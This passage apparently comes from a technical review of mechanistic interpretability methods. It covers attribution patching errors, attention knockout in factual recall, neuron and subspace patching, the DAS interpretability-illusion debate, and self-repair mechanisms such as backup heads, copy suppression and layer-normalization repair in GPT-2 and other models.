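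Hanna and colleagues deal with flat regions by using *integrated gradients*, which averages gradients at points between the two prompts. In the attention example, averaging at score differences of 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 gives an estimated change of −0.35, much closer to the true −0.498. Their method, EAP-IG, calculates the gradient at five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings. EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. Plain EAP takes its gradient on the clean prompt, where the divergence from the clean run is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero for every connection.

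On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits based on exact patching were sometimes better than both. Even exact patching doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because it measures the effect of each connection separately.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the size of the error. For a change δ in a component's activation,

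error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the measure. They found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds, and that the curvature of the component's own activation function was almost unrelated to it. Calculating the first term takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and correct each one.

The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. This version of integrated gradients follows each head's activation separately, which makes it much slower than EAP-IG.

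| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too slow |

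The corrections worked well on IOI in three of these four models but helped little with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimate worse because the change in activation was too large for one step. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in the 8-billion-parameter model.

A ranking of heads can be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads. Its most serious error was head 4.11, which ranked seventh by true effect but twenty-seventh by the estimate. The correction moved it to twelfth. Comparing the second-order term with the original estimate had flagged this head as unreliable, and correcting only flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, using 28% of the compute.

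Newer methods do not always outperform older ones. EAP-GP chooses a different path between the prompts to avoid saturation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared it with EAP-IG on IOI by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. EAP-IG scored 0.87 and EAP-GP scored −0.97. The gap widened when every circuit had to be connected, so missing links did not cause it.

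The best method also depends on the goal. GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful circuits, estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons. Even when the estimates are accurate, the circuit can change with the sample of prompts.

### Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout blocks attention between two positions in certain layers to test whether the model needs to move information between them there. This works because only attention carries information between positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of several neighbouring layers, so that the blocked position receives a weight of exactly zero.

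Softmax still makes the weights sum to one, so the remaining positions receive more. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the experimenter blocks the first position, the weights become

0, 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

Suppose the three values are 10, 2 and 0. Knockout reduces the head's output from 6.6 to 1.5. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax would leave 0.6, so knockout also raises the second position's contribution from 0.6 to 1.5. A drop in performance may come from the missing information or from this extra weight on other words.

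Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. They did this over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject, and this order was the same wherever the subject appeared in the sentence. Within the subject, the last token mattered most, and the prediction usually remained intact when only that token was left available.

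### A three-step account of factual recall

Geva and colleagues combined these results with other experiments to describe recall in three steps.

First, early MLP blocks add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers converted the residual stream at that token into scores for vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten early MLP blocks reduced this share by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

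Second, attention brings the relation to the last position. Third, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to select the right fact about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top word in at least one attention block's output on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68.2% to 30.2%.

Attention does more here than copy the most prominent fact in the subject's vector. When attention produced the answer, the answer's average rank in that vector was about 1,000. In 30.2% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked a subject token to the answer.

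In this account, as in causal tracing, MLP blocks are important at the subject's last token, but lower MLP blocks and attention play a larger role. The evidence for the first and third steps is less direct than the knockout results because it relies on reading intermediate vectors as vocabulary words, which is only approximate, especially in early layers.

### Objections and alternatives to knockout

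Knockout can miss a transfer of information if the information has already moved in an earlier layer or can travel through another word. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce this problem. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers pass the information on. Wider windows of layers produced larger drops, so drops are hard to compare between studies that use different windows.

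A further problem is that blocking attention to the first position considerably lowered the probability of the answer, whichever word stood there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, so this check supports the order of events more strongly than the original effect sizes.

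In a vision-language model, the same mask can stop text positions from attending to an image, which tests when visual information reaches the answer. But an image can occupy hundreds of positions, and blocking all of them may make the softmax shift a large amount of attention to the text as a side effect.

An experimenter can avoid that side effect by *freezing* attention weights at their values from another run. Cheng and colleagues did this to study *steering*, in which a vector added to the residual stream makes a model refuse a request or comply with it. They first used EAP-IG to find the connections that carry the vector's effect in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models. About 8% to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and almost none of the strongest connections led to queries or keys.

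This is weak evidence by itself, because gradients can underestimate the effect of queries and keys. So Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights at their unsteered values. Steering performance fell by only 8.83% across the three models, which supports their conclusion that the vector works mainly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend.

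## What to patch: positions, layers, heads, neurons and subspaces

An experimenter can overwrite the whole residual stream at one token or a single number inside one MLP block. The table lists the usual units, roughly from coarse to fine.

| Unit | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position | Relevant information passes through this position at this depth | Which component wrote it, and information spread over several positions |
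| Output of one attention or MLP block | This block adds something that later layers use | Contributions that need several blocks |
| Attention head | This head's output affects the answer | Signals that several heads write together |
| Neuron | This neuron's activation affects the answer | Signals spread over many neurons, each with a small effect |
| Learned feature | This entry in a trained dictionary affects the answer | Whatever the dictionary fails to capture |
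| Direction or subspace | Changing the activation along this direction affects the answer | Whether the model normally uses that direction |

Patching a large unit moves a lot of information at once, so it is less likely to miss an effect but locates it less precisely. Many studies therefore start with the residual stream and then narrow the search.

### Sweeping layers and positions

Suppose the clean prompt is "Paris is in the country of", the corrupted prompt is "Rome is in the country of", and each word is one token. The table gives invented but typical effects of restoring the clean residual stream in a 12-layer model, where 1 is full recovery.

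| Depth of the patch | "Paris" | "country" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After 4 layers | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After 8 layers | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| After all 12 layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows would be the same in any model, because the prompts differ only in their first word, so restoring its embedding recreates the clean run, and the prediction is computed from the last position alone. The informative part is the depth at which the position where patching works moves from "Paris" to "of", here mostly between layers 4 and 8. Only attention carries information between positions, so heads in those layers must be moving information about the city. After that, restoring the stream at "Paris" comes too late to recover the clean prediction.

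The sweep does not show where the model works out the country. The model could convert "Paris" to "France" at the first position and copy the result to the last, or it could copy "Paris" to the last position and look up the country there. Either would produce this table. Patching the MLP outputs separately at each position can help tell them apart.

When a name spans several tokens, as "The Eiffel Tower" does, the early site tends to appear at the last of them, in the middle layers. This was the pattern in causal tracing, where the experimenters patched windows of layers because patching single blocks had so little effect.

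### Neurons and learned features

A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so patching a neuron changes a single number. Many researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

The main alternative is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which the experimenter patches by changing its coefficient. The rebuilt activation doesn't exactly match the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model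 trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The experimenter can add the missing part back, but it may contain some of the information the patch is supposed to isolate.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units than this history implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. The result depends on using the activations inside the MLP as the units, rather than the coordinates of its output.

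In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing 92.2% of the activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. This shows that most of the influence on a given token comes from neurons that are strongly active there. The ablation selects different neurons for each token, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

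Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture what the neurons do. A model given only a neuron's description estimated the neuron's activation on each token, in text where the neuron is strongly active. These estimates reversed 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. This test gives stronger evidence than checking whether a description fits the texts on which a neuron fires, because it measures the effect on the predictions of the model that contains the neuron.

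The sparsity figure depends on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the Goodfire test left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Under the same rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8% without it. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. A larger model can look sparser by the share of neurons it needs but more distributed by their number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

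In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that many neurons must usually change before a model loses a particular fact. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons that are each understandable. If ablating one neuron leaves the answer intact, that is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part. Even a whole group of neurons may play a part when ablating it leaves the answer intact, because distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact, as Chen, Cao and colleagues report in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*.

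Shone and Dunlap also looked at what a neuron adds to the stream, not just what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about a Gospel writer and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, though these inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. This shows that the vectors can control behaviour, but not that the model normally uses those neurons to produce it.

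### Patching one direction

A signal spread over many neurons may still lie along a single direction in the space of their activations. Let b be the activation in the run the experimenter wants to change, a the activation from the other prompt, and v a vector of length 1. Patching along v gives

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The dot product v·b is the *projection* of b onto v. The formula replaces this projection with that of a and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For a subspace with several dimensions, the experimenter puts perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix V and calculates

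patched = b + VVᵀ(a − b)

Patching a neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in that neuron's entry and 0 in all others. If V covers the whole space, the patched activation equals a, as in ordinary patching.

Some evidence suggests that sentence structure occupies subspaces of this kind. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) approximated models' internal vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" as a sum of terms, each binding a word to its grammatical role. Patches built from this approximation worked about as well as standard ones. A unit such as "the subject of the sentence" may therefore be well defined even if no single neuron corresponds to it.

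*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to learn which subspace to patch.

1. Choose a property, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second, and a place in the network to look for it.
2. Take pairs of prompts and work out what the model should answer if the property, and nothing else, came from the other prompt.
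3. Patch along a trial direction and measure how far the logit of that answer exceeds the logit of the other name.
4. Adjust the direction to increase this difference, keeping the model's weights fixed, and repeat.
5. Test the direction on new prompts.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

### How a direction can work by the wrong route

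DAS rewards any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can mislead. For example, suppose a component has two coordinates. The first varies with the input but has no effect downstream. The second can affect the output but is 0 on every input. The component's activation is (0, 0) on the prompt being patched and (1, 0) on the other prompt.

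Copying the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it, and copying the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The projections are 0 and 1/√2, so the result is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second coordinate is now 0.5, and the output changes. The patch carries information from a coordinate the model ignores into one that is inactive on real inputs. The paper calls the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45°. Training v for the largest effect therefore favours an equal mixture of the two directions.

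The hidden layer of an MLP block has many dimensions in which such mixtures can occur. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, and the block's output matrix turns their activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Suppose an earlier head writes a signal to the residual stream for a later head to read, and the MLP between them plays no part in the task. The MLP's neurons still respond to the signal, which provides the disconnected direction. Some combination of them could also write the same signal, which provides the dormant direction.

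### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect on IOI with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. "Mary" is the right answer to both, but a patch that transfers the names' positions should make the model answer "John". They trained DAS at the last token in layer 8, once on the MLP's neurons and once on the residual stream after the layer. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weights map to zero, using the MLP's output matrix for the first direction and the name movers' query matrices for the second. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, with the share of answers it reversed in brackets.

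| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | −8% (0.0%) | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) |
| Residual stream | 123.6% (54.8%) | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

In the MLP, patching the learned direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, and removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results.

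A further test used random weights in place of the MLP's own when finding and patching a direction, but kept the real MLP's ordinary output in the model. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the patch's success must come from the block's place in the network.

The factual-recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, DAS learned a direction in the MLP's neurons at the last subject token, intended to change the model's answer from, for example, "Paris" to "Rome". Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect vanished without their disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

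Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at a bottleneck such as the residual stream, where the signal cannot bypass the patch, and testing more than the final answer. On IOI, they checked which components write to the residual-stream direction in ordinary runs. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values for the two name orders, as the published circuit predicts. Training on subsets of those heads gave similar directions.

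Repeating the search on random weights is a useful control more generally. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. If DAS can find a direction just as easily in an untrained component, that direction is poor evidence about what the component learned in training.

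### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information, and they also dispute the evidence. (Geiger is an author of the published version of the original paper too.)

One objection is that the MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, which researchers who use DAS would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in an appendix that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a single component can matter without reversing the answer. The 46.7% reduction in logit difference supports that view, but it also means that the MLP direction would not have met the usual DAS standard for success.

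The objection to the factual-recall experiment is more damaging, because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. DAS could therefore succeed with any direction that produced the other answer. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The objection does not apply to the IOI test, which used new names and sentence templates.

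Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction, the part that cannot affect the output, can make a genuine direction look spurious. In their example, a network converts an input x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. When the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value from an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the disconnected part of this direction, the same patch raises the output by only 0.8, to 1.8, which is a fifth of the original change.

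However, this figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it recovers the full change, but so does the illusory diagonal through the first two units. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine direction. Either way, the test fails to separate the two directions in this network. It is more informative in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

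Patching the whole component works better in the example. Copying the first two units together gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which shows that the network was not using the diagonal. However, patching a component that makes two opposing contributions could also show no overall effect.

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the experiment. A dormant route is a real property of the network and may be useful to someone who wants to control the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model uses on ordinary prompts.

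### Local by one unit, distributed by another

Both groups found a strong position signal in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues then used the same method on smaller units at the last token. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy of a single learned direction.

| Unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | about 11% |
| Output of the layer's attention block | about 48% |
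| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | about 69% |
| Any single head in layer 8 | 0% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | under 20% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed over all the heads in layer 8. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 did the most damage, which agrees with the IOI circuit, where both are S-inhibition heads. Someone who patched only the residual stream might conclude that one direction in the layer holds the signal, while patching only single heads might lead them to conclude that no head carries it.

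The measure exaggerates the contrast because a head that supplies part of the signal scores 0% if its part is too small to reverse any answer. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads and measured logit difference, they detected both 8.6 and 8.10, so heads that jointly supply a signal can still have measurable effects individually.

A single direction can also be too narrow a unit. Wu and colleagues searched layer 7 for the position signal across all 16 tokens before the last and reached only 3%. They infer that the information first emerges at layer 8. But in the circuit Wang and colleagues described, earlier heads write position information at the second "John", and S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read it from there. The information may be present at layer 7 in a form that one direction doesn't capture.

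The same ambiguity arises with neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.03 to a logit difference of 3. Patching any one of them recovers only 1% of the effect, so the behaviour looks distributed. But if their activations rise and fall together, patching along a single direction in their activation space recovers the whole effect, and the behaviour looks local.

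## Self-repair: when other components make up for an ablation

When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the average logit difference on IOI prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had already labelled *backup* name movers, helped make up for the loss. Their combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This OR-type redundancy explains the interaction described earlier, where ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

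This is an example of *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network offset an ablation by changing their output. Someone who used only ablation would conclude that the name movers supply about 11% of the logit difference.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

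Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and the ablation removes this contribution. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3. This means later components worked less well without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

The formula measures repair net of breakage, so it can give zero when both occur in equal amounts. It also works only for components that write directly to the answer. An S-inhibition head has almost no direct effect, so the formula counts nearly all the damage from ablating it as breakage, even if other heads make up for part of the loss.

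### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated one attention or MLP block at a time at the last position, using replacement values from 15 other prompts. They recorded every block's direct effect on the model's top token before and after each ablation.

McGrath et al. expected an ablation to do at least as much damage as the loss of the layer's direct effect, because it also deprives later layers of an input. On most prompts and in most layers, it did less. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

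Late MLP blocks responded in another way. In ordinary runs, many of them lower the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. After the ablation, they lowered it less. A toy model shows how the two responses differ. Let an early component contribute x to the output, and let a later component respond to it:

- With complete erasure, the later component always contributes −x. The total is 0 with or without the early component.
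- With complete takeover, the later component contributes 0 while the early one is intact, and x once it is missing. The total is x either way.

Ablating the early component has no effect on the output in either case. This result is accurate for erasure, because the component never had any net influence, but misleading for takeover, because the component was producing the whole output before the ablation.

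In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations of attention in layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Much of the compensation came from other attention blocks when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from reduced erasure. On average, compensation was incomplete for every layer after the thirteenth.

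### Copy suppression

One head in GPT-2 small shows how reduced erasure can happen without anything in the network detecting damage. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They found that it does much the same thing on ordinary web text:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
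2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account by removing everything the head does except these steps. These steps alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, which leaves head 10.7 less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after this ablation. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change.

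The backup heads also respond to the name movers, but in the opposite direction.

| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" and so copies it less | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit |

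It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues tested a natural candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When they removed it from the signal reaching the backup heads' queries, most of those heads behaved much as before, so they must be reading something else that the name movers write.

Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. Ablating a single negative head therefore understates its effect.

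### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on The Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. They ablated one head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

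Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect poorly predicted how much ablation would change the logit. On some tokens, ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

One of the two mechanisms found to contribute to self-repair is reduced erasure, which was traced to individual neurons in the last MLP block. After one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last block also changed by small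 amounts that largely cancelled out.

### Repair by layer normalization

The other mechanism works through layer normalization rather than through an attention head or neuron. Before the unembedding, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation changes S.

Let r be the final residual stream and u the unembedding column for the right token, so the logit is r·u / S. Suppose the ablation changes the stream by Δh and the scale to S′, and no later component responds. The new logit is

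(r + Δh)·u / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured at the old scale, is Δh·u / S. Subtracting the old logit and rearranging gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Take an old logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5:

0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalization has repaired 0.19. A 2% change in the scale makes up for more than a third of the drop because it applies to the entire logit, of which the head supplied only a small part.

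The scale usually shrinks because a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so replacing its output with an unrelated vector reduces the stream's norm. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank (S/S′ > 1) on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

The amount of repair also depends on the measure. If the experimenter measures a logit difference, the first term multiplies that difference instead of the full logit. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so with the same ratio and direct loss, normalization repairs only 0.06.

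Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they call this figure a rough indication. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because some values were extreme. They note that the average could therefore partly reflect normalization repairing more than the entire direct effect in 30% of cases. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

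### Finding backup heads by conditional co-ablation

A backup head that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on a component's activation, gradient and separate ablation effect can fail to distinguish them. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, starts from a set of components that the researcher already considers important, here the three name movers, and scores every other head u by

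score(u) = size of u's ablation effect without the name movers − size of its effect with them

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities and averaged over prompts. It is zero if the ablation raises every logit by the same amount, and it can be computed without choosing right and wrong answers. The score needs two runs per head, plus two that all heads share. The change in u's effect on the logits includes every term of the interaction expansion that links u to the name movers, so those terms don't have to be calculated one by one.

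Among 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method scored a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). The best score computed from the intact model alone, a variant of attribution patching, had an AUC of 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave an AUC of at most 0.767, because heads that were already important before the removal also score high.

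Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues first repeated the search with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage from ablating them. The AUC fell to 0.40, so the method was not just finding heads that matter more in any damaged model. They then ablated the name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their clean outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backup heads instead.

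Finding the exact set of backup heads is harder. Gong and colleagues ablated the eight highest-scoring heads together with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, and the gap was 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the selected ones, although the selected heads came closer to the documented result by KL divergence. On other groups of heads, including induction heads, the score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

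### Does a component switch on, or was it already pushing back?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the idea that self-repair has no common mechanism. It argues that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated component in the clean run, and that ablation only changes the strength of the signal they receive.

Testing this requires control over how much signal the experimenter removes. The paper uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that four instruction-tuned models have to classify. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the answer. The experimenter sets such a neuron to a chosen value, and the *dose* is

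dose = (new value − midpoint) / (clean value − midpoint)

where the midpoint lies halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements. A dose of 1 is the clean run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other statement.

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 2, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. With values of 5 and 3, the same ablation gives doses of −4 and 4. Zero ablation therefore applies a different dose to each prompt, and the experimenter doesn't choose these doses.

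The paper then measures how much each later neuron or direction contributes to the right answer at each dose, and fits a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, which helps less when the signal is stronger, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.78 and a γ of −1.16 on true statements, so the line gives a contribution of −2.94 in the clean run and −1.78 at a dose of 0. In an ablation study, this rise of 1.16 would count as self-repair, although the neuron follows the same rule throughout.

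Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. This is evidence against a component that stays inactive until the signal falls below some threshold. The relation may not be exactly linear, since a slight curve fitted the same points better and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

The paper's IOI experiment varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured how ten heads in later layers responded. Seven followed the law, all of them as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two backup heads barely responded. The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the experiment also controlled 10.7.

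The account fits copy suppression very well. It is less informative about backup heads, because a head can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. A head with an own value of 0.3 and a γ of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the clean run and 0.3 at a dose of 0, so it helps before the ablation and helps more afterward, as a backup does. The eight backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment also made a positive contribution before the ablation, so they are better described as "already active" than as "already opposed".

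### Why the two accounts differ

The two studies' figures for normalization measure different things. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalization, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Rushing and Nanda include the amplification of everything else in the residual stream, so a 2% increase in scale adds 0.2 to a logit of 10. The later paper measures how much normalization changes the contribution of a single direction. The same 2% would change the Qwen neuron's contribution from −2.94 to −3.00, a tiny change in the wrong direction to count as repair.

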